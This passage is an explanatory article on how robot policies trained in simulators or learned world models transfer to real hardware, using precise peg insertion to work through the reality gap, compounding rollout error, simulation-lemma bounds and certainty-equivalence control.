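# Small modelling errors and precise control: how policies trained on simulated or learned dynamics fail or succeed on real robots

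## Dynamics models, policies and the reality gap

Many robots now learn to move by practising in a model of the world, which may be a hand-written physics program or a neural network fitted to recordings. The model predicts what the robot and its surroundings will do next, so a learning algorithm can try millions of movements at low cost and without damaging a robot. The result is a policy, a function that chooses the robot's next action from its sensor readings. If the policy works on a real robot without further training, engineers call this zero-shot transfer.

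No model matches reality exactly, and roboticists call the mismatch the reality gap, or the sim-to-real gap. The harm it does varies greatly from task to task. Transfer from simulation played a key role in the drone controllers that outperformed human racing champions (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, 2026). Policies trained entirely in simulation also routinely work on legged robots, but tasks in which a robot handles objects typically still need some real-world data, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Putting a peg into a close-fitting hole is one of the harder tasks to transfer, and it is simple enough to describe completely.

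### A peg, a hole and a few symbols

Suppose a robot arm already holds a peg and must push it into a hole in a metal plate. The *state* at time step $t$, written $s_t$, is everything about the scene that affects what happens next: the arm's joint angles and speeds, the way the peg sits in the gripper, the position of the hole. The *action* $a_t$ is the command that goes to the motors, typically a small change in the target angle of each joint. Physics then produces the next state,

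$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t),$$

where $f$ stands for the true dynamics. Nobody can write $f$ down in full. A *dynamics model* $\hat f$ is any rule that approximates it, and the *one-step error* is the distance between $\hat f(s_t, a_t)$ and $f(s_t, a_t)$ when both start from the same true state. (Where chance plays a part, $f$ gives a distribution over next states instead of a single one.)

The arm's computer has an *observation* $o_t$ instead of $s_t$, made up of joint readings and perhaps a camera image or an estimate of where the hole is. The policy $\pi$ turns this observation into an action, $a_t = \pi(o_t)$. Because each action follows from a fresh observation, the policy can correct earlier mistakes that show up in the readings. This is *feedback*, and a robot that replays a fixed list of commands lacks it. A single reading often leaves out too much, so designers give the policy a short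 history. In *Blind Precise Assembly*, Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026) give their insertion policy the last 0.6 seconds of joint readings and its own past actions, with no camera or force sensor. Contact appears in that history as a joint moving differently from its command.

Training also needs a score. The *reward* $r_t$ is a number that the policy earns at each step, and Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reach to Insert*, use about the plainest one possible: 1 if the insertion succeeds, 0 otherwise. The *return* adds up the rewards of an attempt, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

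$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ starting from state $s$. An attempt that succeeds at step $T$ has a return of $\gamma^T$. At 15 decisions a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is 0.74 for an insertion that takes two seconds and 0.22 for one that takes ten, so a high value means that the policy inserts the peg both reliably and quickly. A failed attempt has a return of 0 whether the peg comes to rest a tenth of a millimetre beside the hole or on the floor, which is one reason why small errors can matter so much here.

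Control engineers use other names for the same quantities. They call the policy a feedback law and minimise a cost, whereas reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by trial and reward, maximises a return (Lee, 2026, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*).

To predict more than one step ahead, one applies $\hat f$ to a starting state, then to the resulting prediction, and so on for $H$ steps. The resulting sequence is a *rollout* and $H$ is its *horizon*. For example, ten seconds of insertion at 15 steps a second gives a horizon of 150. From the second step on, the model starts from a predicted state instead of a true one, so early errors feed into later predictions and can grow. This growth is called *compounding error*.

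### Simulators, world models and two ways to use them

A *simulator* is a dynamics model that engineers build from physical laws and measured quantities such as masses and friction coefficients. MuJoCo, PhysX and Isaac Sim are widely used examples. When a simulator's predictions are wrong, engineers can often find the incorrect number or missing mechanism. A *world model* is a neural network that learns to predict from data, and its errors tend to occur where it has little training data. *Physical AI* reports that demonstrations rarely contain failures or unusual contact, so a world model trained on them tends to predict that actions succeed. If no recording shows a jammed peg, the model is unlikely to predict one.

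Researchers also use the term "world model" for other systems, including video generators. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the same laboratory as *Physical AI*, discusses the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's proposed division into renderers, which produce images, simulators, which predict changes of state, and planners, which propose actions. For insertion, the predicted state matters most, because a generated video may look flawless even if the peg in it is half a millimetre off. Engineers also combine hand-built and learned models by fitting residual models, which add learned corrections to an existing simulator.

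Either kind of model can be used in two ways. The first is *planning*. While the arm works, its computer searches the model for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome over the horizon, sends only the first action to the motors, then measures the new state and searches again. Lee describes this loop, which control engineers call model predictive control, and notes that each search must finish before the next command is due. The second is *training a policy inside the model* beforehand, so that the robot can run the policy without the model. Among world models, the Dreamer family trains policies on imagined rollouts, while TD-MPC and V-JEPA 2-AC plan.

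A planner with the wrong friction value predicts badly at every step, but it starts each prediction from a measured state, and correcting the value changes its behaviour immediately. If a policy was trained with the wrong value, the effects remain in its weights until it is retrained. Both are vulnerable to model exploitation, in which optimization settles on actions that look good only because of the model's errors.

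### Where the gap comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is how far the simulated dynamics and sensor readings differ from the real ones, averaged over the states and actions that occur on the real system. Because of this averaging, a simulator that badly mispredicts how a peg falls from a metre up can still have a small reality gap for a robot that never drops one. The performance gap is the difference in a policy's score, $|\hat V^\pi - V^\pi|$, where $\hat V^\pi$ is the policy's value in the model and $V^\pi$ its value in reality. A policy that fails equally often in simulation and in reality has a performance gap of zero, so the gap is hard to interpret without the real success rate. Aljalbout and colleagues also hold that removing the reality gap entirely is impossible but unnecessary, because a sufficiently robust policy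 transfers anyway.

Their classification divides the causes of the reality gap into dynamics, perception and sensing, actuation and control, and system design. For the peg, the worst dynamics errors are probably in friction and contact. Real surfaces stick, slip and deform, and physics engines simplify this behaviour to run faster. *CLASH* (2026), a paper on learning to correct simulated collisions, describes two common simplifications. Engines replace the smooth cone of possible friction forces with a flat-sided approximation, so friction may point in a slightly wrong direction, and they soften contacts, so solid bodies overlap a little. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) explains that the overlap equals the load times the softness of the contact. With a softness of one micrometre per newton, a peg that presses on the wall with 20 newtons sinks in by 0.02 mm, which is the whole clearance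 of the tightest holes in recent insertion trials. *CRISP* (2026) compares its own simulator for contact-heavy tasks with MuJoCo and Isaac Sim on a peg with 0.05 to 0.2 mm of tolerance, and finds that none of the three strictly prevents overlap.

Software faults in simulators also add to the reality gap. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines 99 faulty episodes in which PhysX placed a can a median of 21.5 mm inside the wall of a basket, during a time step in which the can had moved less than 1 mm. This happened because small pieces of a thin wall fell below a fixed numerical threshold. Using the threshold from a later version reduced the number of faulty episodes in a scripted test of the same task from 18 to 1.

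Motors introduce errors before the peg touches anything. Simulators commonly assume that the torque a policy commands appears at the joint instantly. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) lists several ways real motors differ from simulated ones: their inertia and damping have different values, and they have friction and cogging, a slight unevenness in the motor's pull as it turns. Many simulators also pause while the policy computes, as Lee points out, whereas a real arm keeps moving. *Booster Gym* (2025) reports a delay of 9 to 12 milliseconds on a humanoid robot between sending a joint command and the joint starting to move. An arm travelling at 50 mm per second covers about half a millimetre in that time.

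Yet an error of this kind can also do no visible harm. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a robotic fish whose policy was trained with a simulated motor that had no delay and no joint damping. The fish swam in the pool trials, although later measurements showed a delay of about 14 milliseconds and considerable damping.

An error in the modelled mass causes an error in position. Suppose a joint holds its angle like a spring with a stiffness of 20 newton-metres per radian, the value Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026) set on a humanoid's arms in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*. If the arm is horizontal and the gripper and peg, half a metre from the joint, weigh 100 grams more than the model assumes, the extra weight turns the joint by about 0.025 radians and the peg hangs 12 mm lower than predicted. A stiffer joint sags less but pushes harder when the peg meets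 the plate.

Wrong geometry can make a task impossible in simulation. MuJoCo handles collisions between convex shapes, so software has to cut a plate with a hole into convex pieces, and automatic tools do this only approximately. Bronars and colleagues found that these tools leave scraps of wall inside the hole. When they released a centred, aligned 16 mm peg from 1 mm above a hole with 0.1 mm of clearance, it stopped at the rim or jammed on the default plate from every automatic method they compared. It fell cleanly through a plate they had built from exact pieces. A policy trained on a faulty plate gets no reward for the correct motion.

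Sensing errors occur even when the physics model is right. Aljalbout and colleagues note that real sensor noise depends on the situation and persists over time, while many simulators add simple random noise of fixed size. In peg insertion, the most important reading is the estimated position of the hole, and Nguyen and colleagues report that its error is orders of magnitude larger than the 0.02 to 0.1 mm clearance of their holes. On the tightest hole, a learned policy that sent its commands through a conventional position controller succeeded in 11 of 50 trials when the estimate was exact and in none of 50 when it was 5 mm off.

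System design covers the remaining sources of the reality gap, including lost messages, safety stops that exist only on the hardware, and rewards that depend on information no real robot has. *Physical AI* adds the example of a simulated success test that counts a peg as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though the peg would not hold in a real fixture. The simulated score is then too high even if the simulator computes every force correctly.

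### Precision

Half a millimetre is nothing in one task and fatal in another, so the error has to be set against the task. Define *precision* as a ratio:

$$P = \frac{\text{error the task tolerates}}{\text{error the system makes}}$$

Above 1 there is room to spare, and the further $P$ falls below 1, the more the robot needs some means of correcting itself.

Take a gripper that opens to 85 mm and a soft toy 60 mm wide. There are 12.5 mm to spare on either side, and the toy gives way if a finger bumps it. With a camera that locates objects to within 2 mm, $P$ is about 6. Now give the same arm and camera a peg with 0.05 mm of clearance. Meng and colleagues count clearance as the difference between the two diameters, so a centred peg can shift by only 0.025 mm in any direction. $P$ is about 0.0125, which makes the system's error 80 times too large. Tilt is just as strict: once 20 mm of the peg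 is inside, the walls allow roughly a seventh of a degree. (Bronars and colleagues count clearance per side, which halves the figure for the same hole, so numbers from different papers need a check before anyone compares them.)

The denominator of $P$ is the error that remains when it matters, after any corrections the robot has made along the way, so feedback can raise $P$ with the same camera and model. The policy of Nguyen and colleagues does this by sliding the peg over the plate in a roughly spiral pattern until the tip catches the edge of the hole. Tolerance can also be something other than a distance, such as how far a walking robot's body can tip before no step can prevent a fall.

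### When a small error matters

The fish and the peg show that the size of a modelling error does not by itself decide the outcome. When does a small error in $\hat f$ ruin the real task, and what can training do about it? Aljalbout and colleagues divide the remedies into those that reduce the gap and those that aim to make the policy work despite it. The first group includes *system identification*, which fits a model's parameters to recordings of the real robot. The second includes *domain randomization*, which trains one policy across many simulators with varied physical parameters.

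Four kinds of evidence bear on both halves of the question. Mathematical results show how much damage a given one-step error can do under stated assumptions, but not whether a particular robot meets those assumptions, which the abrupt forces of contact often break. Experiments in which one simulator stands in for reality give exact errors and can be repeated freely, but both simulators may omit the same physics. Comparisons with recordings test a model against real data, for instance by replaying a real robot's commands in a simulator and measuring how far the two trajectories diverge. The replayed commands do not react to the simulated state, however, so this test reveals little about how well a policy with feedback would perform. Trials on hardware measure real performance directly, but they are slow and therefore small. Fifty attempts, about half of them successful, leave an uncertainty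 of about 14 percentage points either way, and a success rate alone does not identify which error caused the failures.

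## How small prediction errors grow along a rollout

The smallest example of compounding error needs a single number. Let $x$ be the sideways position of the peg in millimetres, and suppose that at every step the true dynamics multiply $x$ by a constant $a$ and add the command, $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t$. The model has the right $a$, but each of its predictions is $\varepsilon = 0.01$ mm too large. Start both at the same place, feed both the same commands and subtract. The commands cancel, and the error $e_t$ of the rollout obeys

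$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + \varepsilon, \qquad e_n = \varepsilon\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{n-1}).$$

| | after 10 steps | after 50 steps | after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.9$ | 0.07 mm | 0.10 mm | 0.10 mm |
| $a = 1$ | 0.10 mm | 0.50 mm | 1.0 mm |
| $a = 1.1$ | 0.16 mm | 11.6 mm | 1,378 mm |

All three rows have the same one-step error, and their errors are still similar after ten steps. After fifty steps, the errors differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

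In this example, the physics of the system determines $a$. A damped joint that a spring pulls back to its target has $a$ below 1, so old errors fade and the total never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-a)$. A box on a table has $a = 1$ because it stays where the last push left it, so errors in its position persist. Anything that has to balance has $a$ above 1. For example, a one-metre inverted pendulum, a common simplified model of a standing robot, multiplies a growing deviation by about 23 every second, which at 50 steps a second means $a \approx 1.065$.

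Making the model ten times more accurate helps some of these systems much more than others. With $a = 1$, the rollout can run ten times longer before it reaches the same error, but with $a = 1.1$ it can run only about 24 steps longer, however accurate the model was to begin with. This difference matters little for the tight peg in the previous section, which can shift by only 0.025 mm, because the error exceeds that in all three rows at the third step. Over so few steps, the outcome depends on the one-step error and on how soon a new observation replaces the prediction.

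In the 1990s, a hydraulic arm with seven joints learned to swing a pendulum upright. Atkeson reported in *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that running the learned model forward in time "often blows up", both when the model was inaccurate and when the system was unstable and the current policy failed to stabilise it. Atkeson therefore had the planner choose the whole trajectory at once, with a penalty wherever a step disagreed with the model's prediction from the step before, instead of running the model on its own output. The arm succeeded on its third trial. Changing the penalty's size between 100 and 100,000 made little difference, but planning failed when it was much larger, and learning failed when it was zero.

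### The simulation lemma

To bound how far a wrong model can distort a policy's value, meaning its expected return, most authors start from the simulation lemma of Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning*. Kearns and Singh needed it for an algorithm that explores an unknown environment and has to know when it has visited a state often enough to trust its statistics there. In their version, if the environment has $N$ states and the model gets every transition probability right to within an amount of order $(\epsilon/(N T G))^2$, where $G$ is the largest possible return over $T$ steps, then the value of any policy is right to within $\epsilon$. This version can't be used for a robot, because its joint angles vary continuously and $N$ is therefore infinite.

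Later authors replaced the separate probabilities with one measure of the error in the whole next-state distribution. *Total variation distance*, written $\delta$ here, is the largest difference between the probabilities that model and reality give to any event. It is 0 if the two distributions agree and 1 if they do not overlap at all. (Many papers use the L1 distance, which is twice as large, and their formulas contain an extra ½.) If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model knows them exactly, then for every policy and every starting state

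$$|V^\pi - \hat V^\pi| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

To prove the bound, let $D$ be the largest gap between the two values. Each value is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state. The immediate rewards are the same, so the gap can come only from the next-state term. The model and reality assign a fraction $\delta$ of the probability to different next states, and since values lie between $0$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$, this adds at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ to the gap. Where the next state is the same, its two values may still differ by up to $D$, which adds at most $\gamma D$. So $D \le \gamma\delta/(1-\gamma) + \gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives the bound.

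When $\gamma = 0.99$, the best possible value is 100. If $\delta = 0.001$, each step adds up to 0.099 of new error, which the recursion multiplies by 100, so the value can be wrong by 9.9. Errors in the predicted rewards matter much less, since a reward that is wrong by 0.001 at every step adds only 0.1.

The same error bound can be called quadratic or linear in the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, depending on whether the size of the value is counted as part of the growth. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2022) calls the growth quadratic, while *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) calls it linear, and the best one can hope for in general. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ counts the steps over which errors accumulate. The other is the size of the value, which is the most that a single error can lose,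 and Jiang includes it in a constant. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the bound from 9.9 to 999, about a hundredfold, but the best possible value also rises from 100 to 1,000. As a share of that value, the bound rises from 9.9% to 99.9%, about tenfold.

The linear reading seems more useful for a robot. In the previous section's insertion task, the robot receives a reward of 1 once and the attempt ends, so no value exceeds 1 at any horizon. Only the accumulation factor remains, and the same $\delta$ allows an error of up to 0.099.

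Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the classical proof counts some errors more than once. In its recursion the model misplaces a further $\delta$ of probability at every step, including probability that it has already misplaced, and over a long enough horizon this adds up to more than all the probability there is. They tracked the overlap between the two distributions instead. At least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-\delta)^t$ is left after $t$ steps. With exact rewards this leads to

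$$|V^\pi - \hat V^\pi| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a best possible value of 100, the two bounds compare as follows.

| $\delta$ per step | classical bound | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give a pair of systems that reaches it. In one, the robot collects a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, it has a chance $\delta$ at each step of entering a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. Either system can be the model. If a simulated walker never falls but the real one has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of falling for good, the simulation overestimates the real walker's value by 9.0 out of 100.

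This analysis applies to one fixed policy. If an engineer optimises the policy inside the model, the loss compared with the best policy for the real robot can be twice the error for a fixed policy, or 18 out of 100 in the example. This is because the model may overestimate how well the chosen policy performs and also underestimate the best one.

A $\delta$ of 0.001 is implausibly small for a robot precise enough for assembly. Suppose the true next position scatters around its mean with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model has the right scatter but puts the mean 0.01 mm off. For small offsets, $\delta$ is about 0.4 times the offset divided by $\sigma$, so $\delta = 0.001$ requires a scatter of 4 mm at every step, which is too much for assembly. If $\sigma$ is 0.01 mm, $\delta$ is 0.38 and the tight bound is 97 out of 100. With no scatter, any error in the mean gives $\delta = 1$. The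 lemma's bound is therefore nearly uninformative for precise machines, and it becomes less informative as repeatability improves.

### Errors measured as distances

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, make the same criticism with a small example. The true system adds or subtracts a number $c_1$ at random, and the model adds or subtracts a slightly different number $c_2$. The two sets of outcomes do not overlap, so $\delta$ is 1 however close $c_1$ and $c_2$ are. Asadi and colleagues instead use the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it is $|c_1 - c_2|$, and when each distribution has only one possible outcome, it is the distance between those outcomes.

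A bound on distances needs some limit on how fast the dynamics can pull neighbouring states apart. The *Lipschitz constant* $K$ of a function is the smallest number such that two inputs a distance $d$ apart always give outputs at most $Kd$ apart. In the scalar example $K$ is $a$. Asadi and colleagues prove that if the one-step error is at most $\Delta$ everywhere, and model and reality receive the same actions, then the error after $n$ steps is at most

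$$\Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}).$$

This is the scalar recurrence as an upper bound for systems of any dimension. The proof uses an intermediate state, the one the model predicts from the true previous state. The rollout's distance from the intermediate state is at most $K$ times the previous error, since the model produced both, and the true state is within $\Delta$ of it. The intermediate state can also be computed by applying the true dynamics to the model's previous state, so $K$ can be the constant of the model or of the true dynamics, whichever is smaller. The bound is tight if the dynamics are linear and deterministic.

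Using the smaller constant seems to favour smooth models of jerky systems, but it helps less at a contact. A peg that comes down just inside the edge of a hole drops in, while one that comes down a micrometre further out stays on the plate. A continuous model cannot reproduce this jump, so close to the edge it must be wrong by at least half the jump on one side or the other, and that error goes into $\Delta$.

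In the scalar example the commands were fixed, whereas a policy reacts to the state, so a wrong predicted state also produces a wrong action. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, include this. As in the Dreamer models, the learned model also predicts the rewards. Let $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ be the Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics, the reward and the policy, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ be the worst one-step errors in state and reward. For dynamics without randomness, the return in the model differs from the real one by at most

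$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r (1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\,\bigl(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\bigr)}\;\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}, \qquad \text{provided } \gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1.$$

The product $L_f(1+L_\pi)$ replaces $a$. A state error is multiplied by up to $L_f$ directly, and the changed action adds up to $L_f L_\pi$ times the original error. If errors grow faster than discounting shrinks them, the infinite sum diverges and there is no bound. Timor and colleagues leave that case open. Over a finite number of steps, the bound of Asadi and colleagues still holds, but it grows exponentially, as in the table's bottom row.

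The condition can fail even when a policy reduces errors. Take a cart whose next position is its present position plus the command, so that $L_f = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the condition allows the policy to change its command by at most about 1% of any change in position. A policy that commands half the distance back to the target halves every position error at each step, but it has $L_\pi = 0.5$ and fails the condition, since $0.99 \times 1.5$ is about 1.49. The condition adds the sizes of the position's and the command's effects on the next position and ignores their signs, so it counts a correction as an amplification. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a bound of the same shape with a single constant for policy and model together. For the cart under this policy, that constant would be 0.5 if it could be measured directly.

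To measure how loose the bound is where it applies, Timor and colleagues computed both sides of it for 525 small systems in which they knew the true dynamics and had introduced the model error themselves. They built 150 synthetic systems to satisfy the assumptions, and the other 375 were linear systems with a quadratic reward, the standard textbook control problem. The bound held every time. Its median was about 65 times the real gap (29 times for the linear systems and 286 times for the synthetic ones), but in the tightest case the gap reached 99.95% of the bound.

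Dividing future bounds by 65 would be a mistake, because the real gap was below a hundredth of the bound in about two thirds of the synthetic systems and above half of it in most of the others. The formula gives no way to tell which group a new system belongs to. The linear systems in a companion experiment were also much easier cases than a robot that has to keep its balance, with $\gamma = 0.8$ and state errors that shrank to less than a third of their previous size at every step.

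### Squared error or accumulation?

Jiang notes that practitioners regard compounding error as the special weakness of learned models, yet in theory the errors accumulate only linearly, and model-free methods often do worse. One possible explanation, Jiang suggests, is that practitioners do not minimise the one-step error in the lemma.

In the theory, the model is a probability distribution over next states, and training picks the distribution that makes the recorded next states most likely. This reduces $\delta$ if there is enough data and the model class contains the true dynamics. In practice, the network usually outputs a single next state, and training minimises its squared distance to the recorded one, which can be small even when $\delta$ is not.

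Suppose that the peg drops 2 mm into the hole in half the recordings and stays on the rim in the other half, and that the observations beforehand look the same. Predicting a drop of 2 mm gives an average squared error of 2 mm², and so does predicting no drop. Predicting 1 mm gives an average of 1 mm², so the network learns to predict 1 mm, which never happens. The next prediction starts from a state that no recording contains. The network has not been trained on such states, so its later errors may be large. As evidence that this happens, Jiang cites a 2017 study by Erik Talvitie in which models trained on raw pixels easily produced configurations that were impossible in the real system, and errors often accumulated badly afterwards.

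Squared error is a sound choice if nearby states have similar values in the model. If a policy's value changes by at most $L$ per millimetre, a prediction that is 0.01 mm off causes a value error of at most $0.01L$. In linear control problems, values are quadratic in the state, and squared error is equivalent to maximum likelihood when the noise is Gaussian and of known size. Jiang gives this as the reason the method works there. In tight insertion, however, nearby states can have very different values. If the value falls from 0.74 to 0 as the peg moves 0.025 mm off centre, $L$ is about 30 per millimetre, and a single step that is wrong by 0.01 mm can cause a value error of 0.3. The value falls more gradually for a policy that can search for the hole, because being off centre no longer means failure.

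The lemma does not seem to make accumulated error harmless for precise machines. If the unstable system with $a = 1.1$ has the random scatter of 4 mm per step that made $\delta$ equal to 0.001, the model's average position is still 11.6 mm off after 50 steps. But the robot's own scatter has grown to about a metre by then, so the predicted and true distributions differ by a $\delta$ of less than 0.005. The linear growth in the lemma and the exponential growth in the table are therefore both correct descriptions of the same rollout. The lemma is reassuring here only because a system this noisy is unpredictable anyway. Without the noise, the robot would end up 11.6 mm from its predicted position.

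The choice of loss therefore matters most where more than one outcome is possible, as when a peg either jams or slides in, and a model that outputs probabilities can represent both outcomes. Changing the loss does little to correct a small constant bias in an arm that repeats its movements to a hundredth of a millimetre. Luo and colleagues describe another partial remedy, a model that predicts several steps at once from the starting state and the list of actions. The model never takes its own predictions as input within those steps, but the function it has to learn is more complex, so each prediction may be less accurate.

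### What an engineer cannot read off a bound

A worst-case bound has to allow for errors that all push the same way. A friction coefficient that is too low produces such errors, so the constant $\varepsilon$ at the start of this section is a fair model of a wrong parameter. Other errors change sign from step to step. With $a = 1$, fifty independent errors of 0.01 mm with random signs typically add up to 0.07 mm, against 0.5 mm if they all have the same sign, even though the one-step error and the bound are the same in both cases.

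Where the errors occur matters at least as much. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses a maze of four rooms and a model that is perfect in three of them and completely wrong in the fourth. A bound based on the largest one-step error is large for every route, including those that never enter the fourth room. Xiao and colleagues prove a finer bound, which takes the discounted sum of the one-step errors at the states the policy visits in the real system and multiplies it by the Lipschitz constant of the estimated value function.

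Suppose 140 of the peg's 150 steps are free movement with an error of 0.001 mm each, and the last ten are contact with an error of 0.1 mm each. Without discounting, the errors sum to 1.14 mm. Assuming the worst error at every step gives 15 mm. Adding the errors step by step also helps the engineer decide what to improve, since contact contributes 1 mm of the 1.14 mm.

Using that sum requires knowing which states the policy will visit, and these change as the policy trains. Luo and colleagues note that the largest error over all states and actions is hard to measure, and they give a version of the lemma that uses the average error on the recorded data. This version adds a term for how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards up to 1 and a best possible value of 100, that term alone exceeds 10 unless the Kullback–Leibler divergence between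 the two policies, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, stays below about $10^{-7}$. Training in a model is meant to change the policy, so the bound becomes too loose to be useful almost as soon as training begins. Luo and colleagues cite the quadratic growth in these bounds as the reason some researchers keep their rollouts under ten steps.

A bound takes the one-step error as given, so it does not by itself show how much more data would help. Timor and colleagues measured this for small neural networks that learned a synthetic system with a 12-dimensional state. Ten times as much data reduced the squared one-step error by only about 22%, or 12% when the error is measured as a distance. If that rate carried over to the system with $a = 1.1$, ten times the data would allow about one more step of rollout at the same error. The same increase in data reduced the error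 in predicted rewards by about 89%. The exact rates depend on this architecture and system, but predicting a next state means getting many components right instead of one.

Timor and colleagues also used their bound to decide how to divide a data budget between recordings of the dynamics and recordings of rewards. With worst-case Lipschitz constants, the recommended ratio was too high in all 30 linear systems they tried, by a median factor of nearly 2,000. They then replaced the constants with sensitivities, measured by changing the model slightly in the direction of its known error and recording how much the policy's value changed. With these sensitivities, the formula was off by a median of about 5% on a separate set of nonlinear test problems. The measurement requires the true dynamics, at least in the form they used, and evaluating a policy in many altered models may be impractical for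 large systems, as they acknowledge.

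## When feedback absorbs a modelling error

In the previous section, a model error of 0.01 mm per step grew to a prediction error of 11.6 mm after 50 steps in an unstable system ($a = 1.1$). Now suppose the robot measures the position $x$ at every step and commands $u = -0.7x$. The unmodelled 0.01 mm still enters at every step, but the system now multiplies any existing deviation by $1.1 - 0.7 = 0.4$ per step instead of 1.1. The position therefore settles $0.01/(1-0.4) \approx 0.017$ mm from its target, which is within the 0.025 mm of room that the tight peg has.

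Feedback reduces the effect of errors in the modelled dynamics, but it doesn't correct errors in the measurement. If the sensor reads 0.2 mm too high, the same command holds the system about 0.23 mm below its target for as long as it runs.

### Acting as if the model were true

Someone has to choose the gain of 0.7, and the choice usually comes from a model. Control theorists study how wrong that model can be in *linear quadratic control*, where the next state is a linear function of the state and the command, plus random noise, and the cost is quadratic in both. With one dimension and equal weights, the system and the cost are

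$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad \text{cost} = \text{long-run average of } x_t^2 + u_t^2.$$

The best policy is $u = -kx$, with

$$k = \frac{aP}{1+P}, \qquad P^2 = a^2 P + 1.$$

The equation for $P$ is the one-dimensional Riccati equation, and $Px^2$ is the extra future cost of starting at $x$ instead of 0. The lowest possible average cost is $P$ times the variance of the noise. For $a = 1.1$, $P$ is 1.774 and $k$ is 0.703.

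An engineer who does not know $a$ can estimate it, put the estimate into these formulas and use the resulting gain on the real system. This approach, called *certainty equivalence*, treats the estimated model as if it were true. With noise of variance 1, the cost of a gain $k$ on the real system is $(1+k^2)/(1-(a-k)^2)$, provided that $a-k$ is between -1 and 1. The following results are for a true $a$ of 1.1.

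| $a$ in the model | gain $k$ | factor on a real deviation, per step | extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.748 | 0.35 | 0.35% |
| 1.2 | 0.794 | 0.31 | 1.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.618 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.462 | 0.64 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.266 | 0.83 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.153 | 0.95 | 455% |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 1.05 | unbounded |

Halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the loss to a quarter. The reason is that the cost, as a function of the gain, is flat at its minimum. If $k^*$ is the best gain, the extra cost is exactly

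$$\frac{(1+P)\,(k-k^*)^2}{1-(a-k)^2}.$$

An error in $a$ changes the gain by about 0.9 times the error, and the formula squares that change. The lower rows of the table are due to the denominator, which approaches zero as the real system becomes unable to damp deviations. When the modelled $a$ is below about 0.2, the deviations grow.

The model with $a = 1.2$ forecasts badly. Without control, a deviation of 1 mm grows to 117 mm over 50 steps in the real system, but to 9,100 mm in the model. Even for the controller designed from it, the model predicts a cost of 1.952, while the real cost is 1.799. That controller is still nearly optimal, since the best possible cost is 1.774. The simulation lemma bounds the error in the predicted cost, which is 8.5% here and shrinks only in proportion to the modelling error. The modelling error affects the choice of controller much less, because a model can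 be wrong about the cost of every gain and still put the minimum in nearly the right place.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved the general version in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*. If the estimated matrices of a linear system are within a small enough $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, the extra cost is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. They also proved this for controllers that receive only noisy, partial measurements. Estimation errors typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so ten times as much data reduces the extra cost to about a tenth.

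The error may have to be very small for the main theorem of Mania and colleagues to apply. In the scalar example, the theorem's condition fails once the error in $a$ exceeds about 0.0007, although the real loop stays stable for any estimate between about 0.2 and 2.4. The theorem is therefore better evidence for how loss grows with model error than for how much error a given robot tolerates. Mania and colleagues also compare certainty equivalence with an earlier controller by Dean and others that explicitly allows for model uncertainty. That controller's guarantee covers larger errors, but its loss shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so it is safer with a rough model but needlessly cautious with a good one. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the same trade-off in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, where domain randomization with a suitable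 distribution matches the fast rate of certainty equivalence.

The quadratic law also extends to nonlinear systems that are smooth. In *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (2023), the extra cost is

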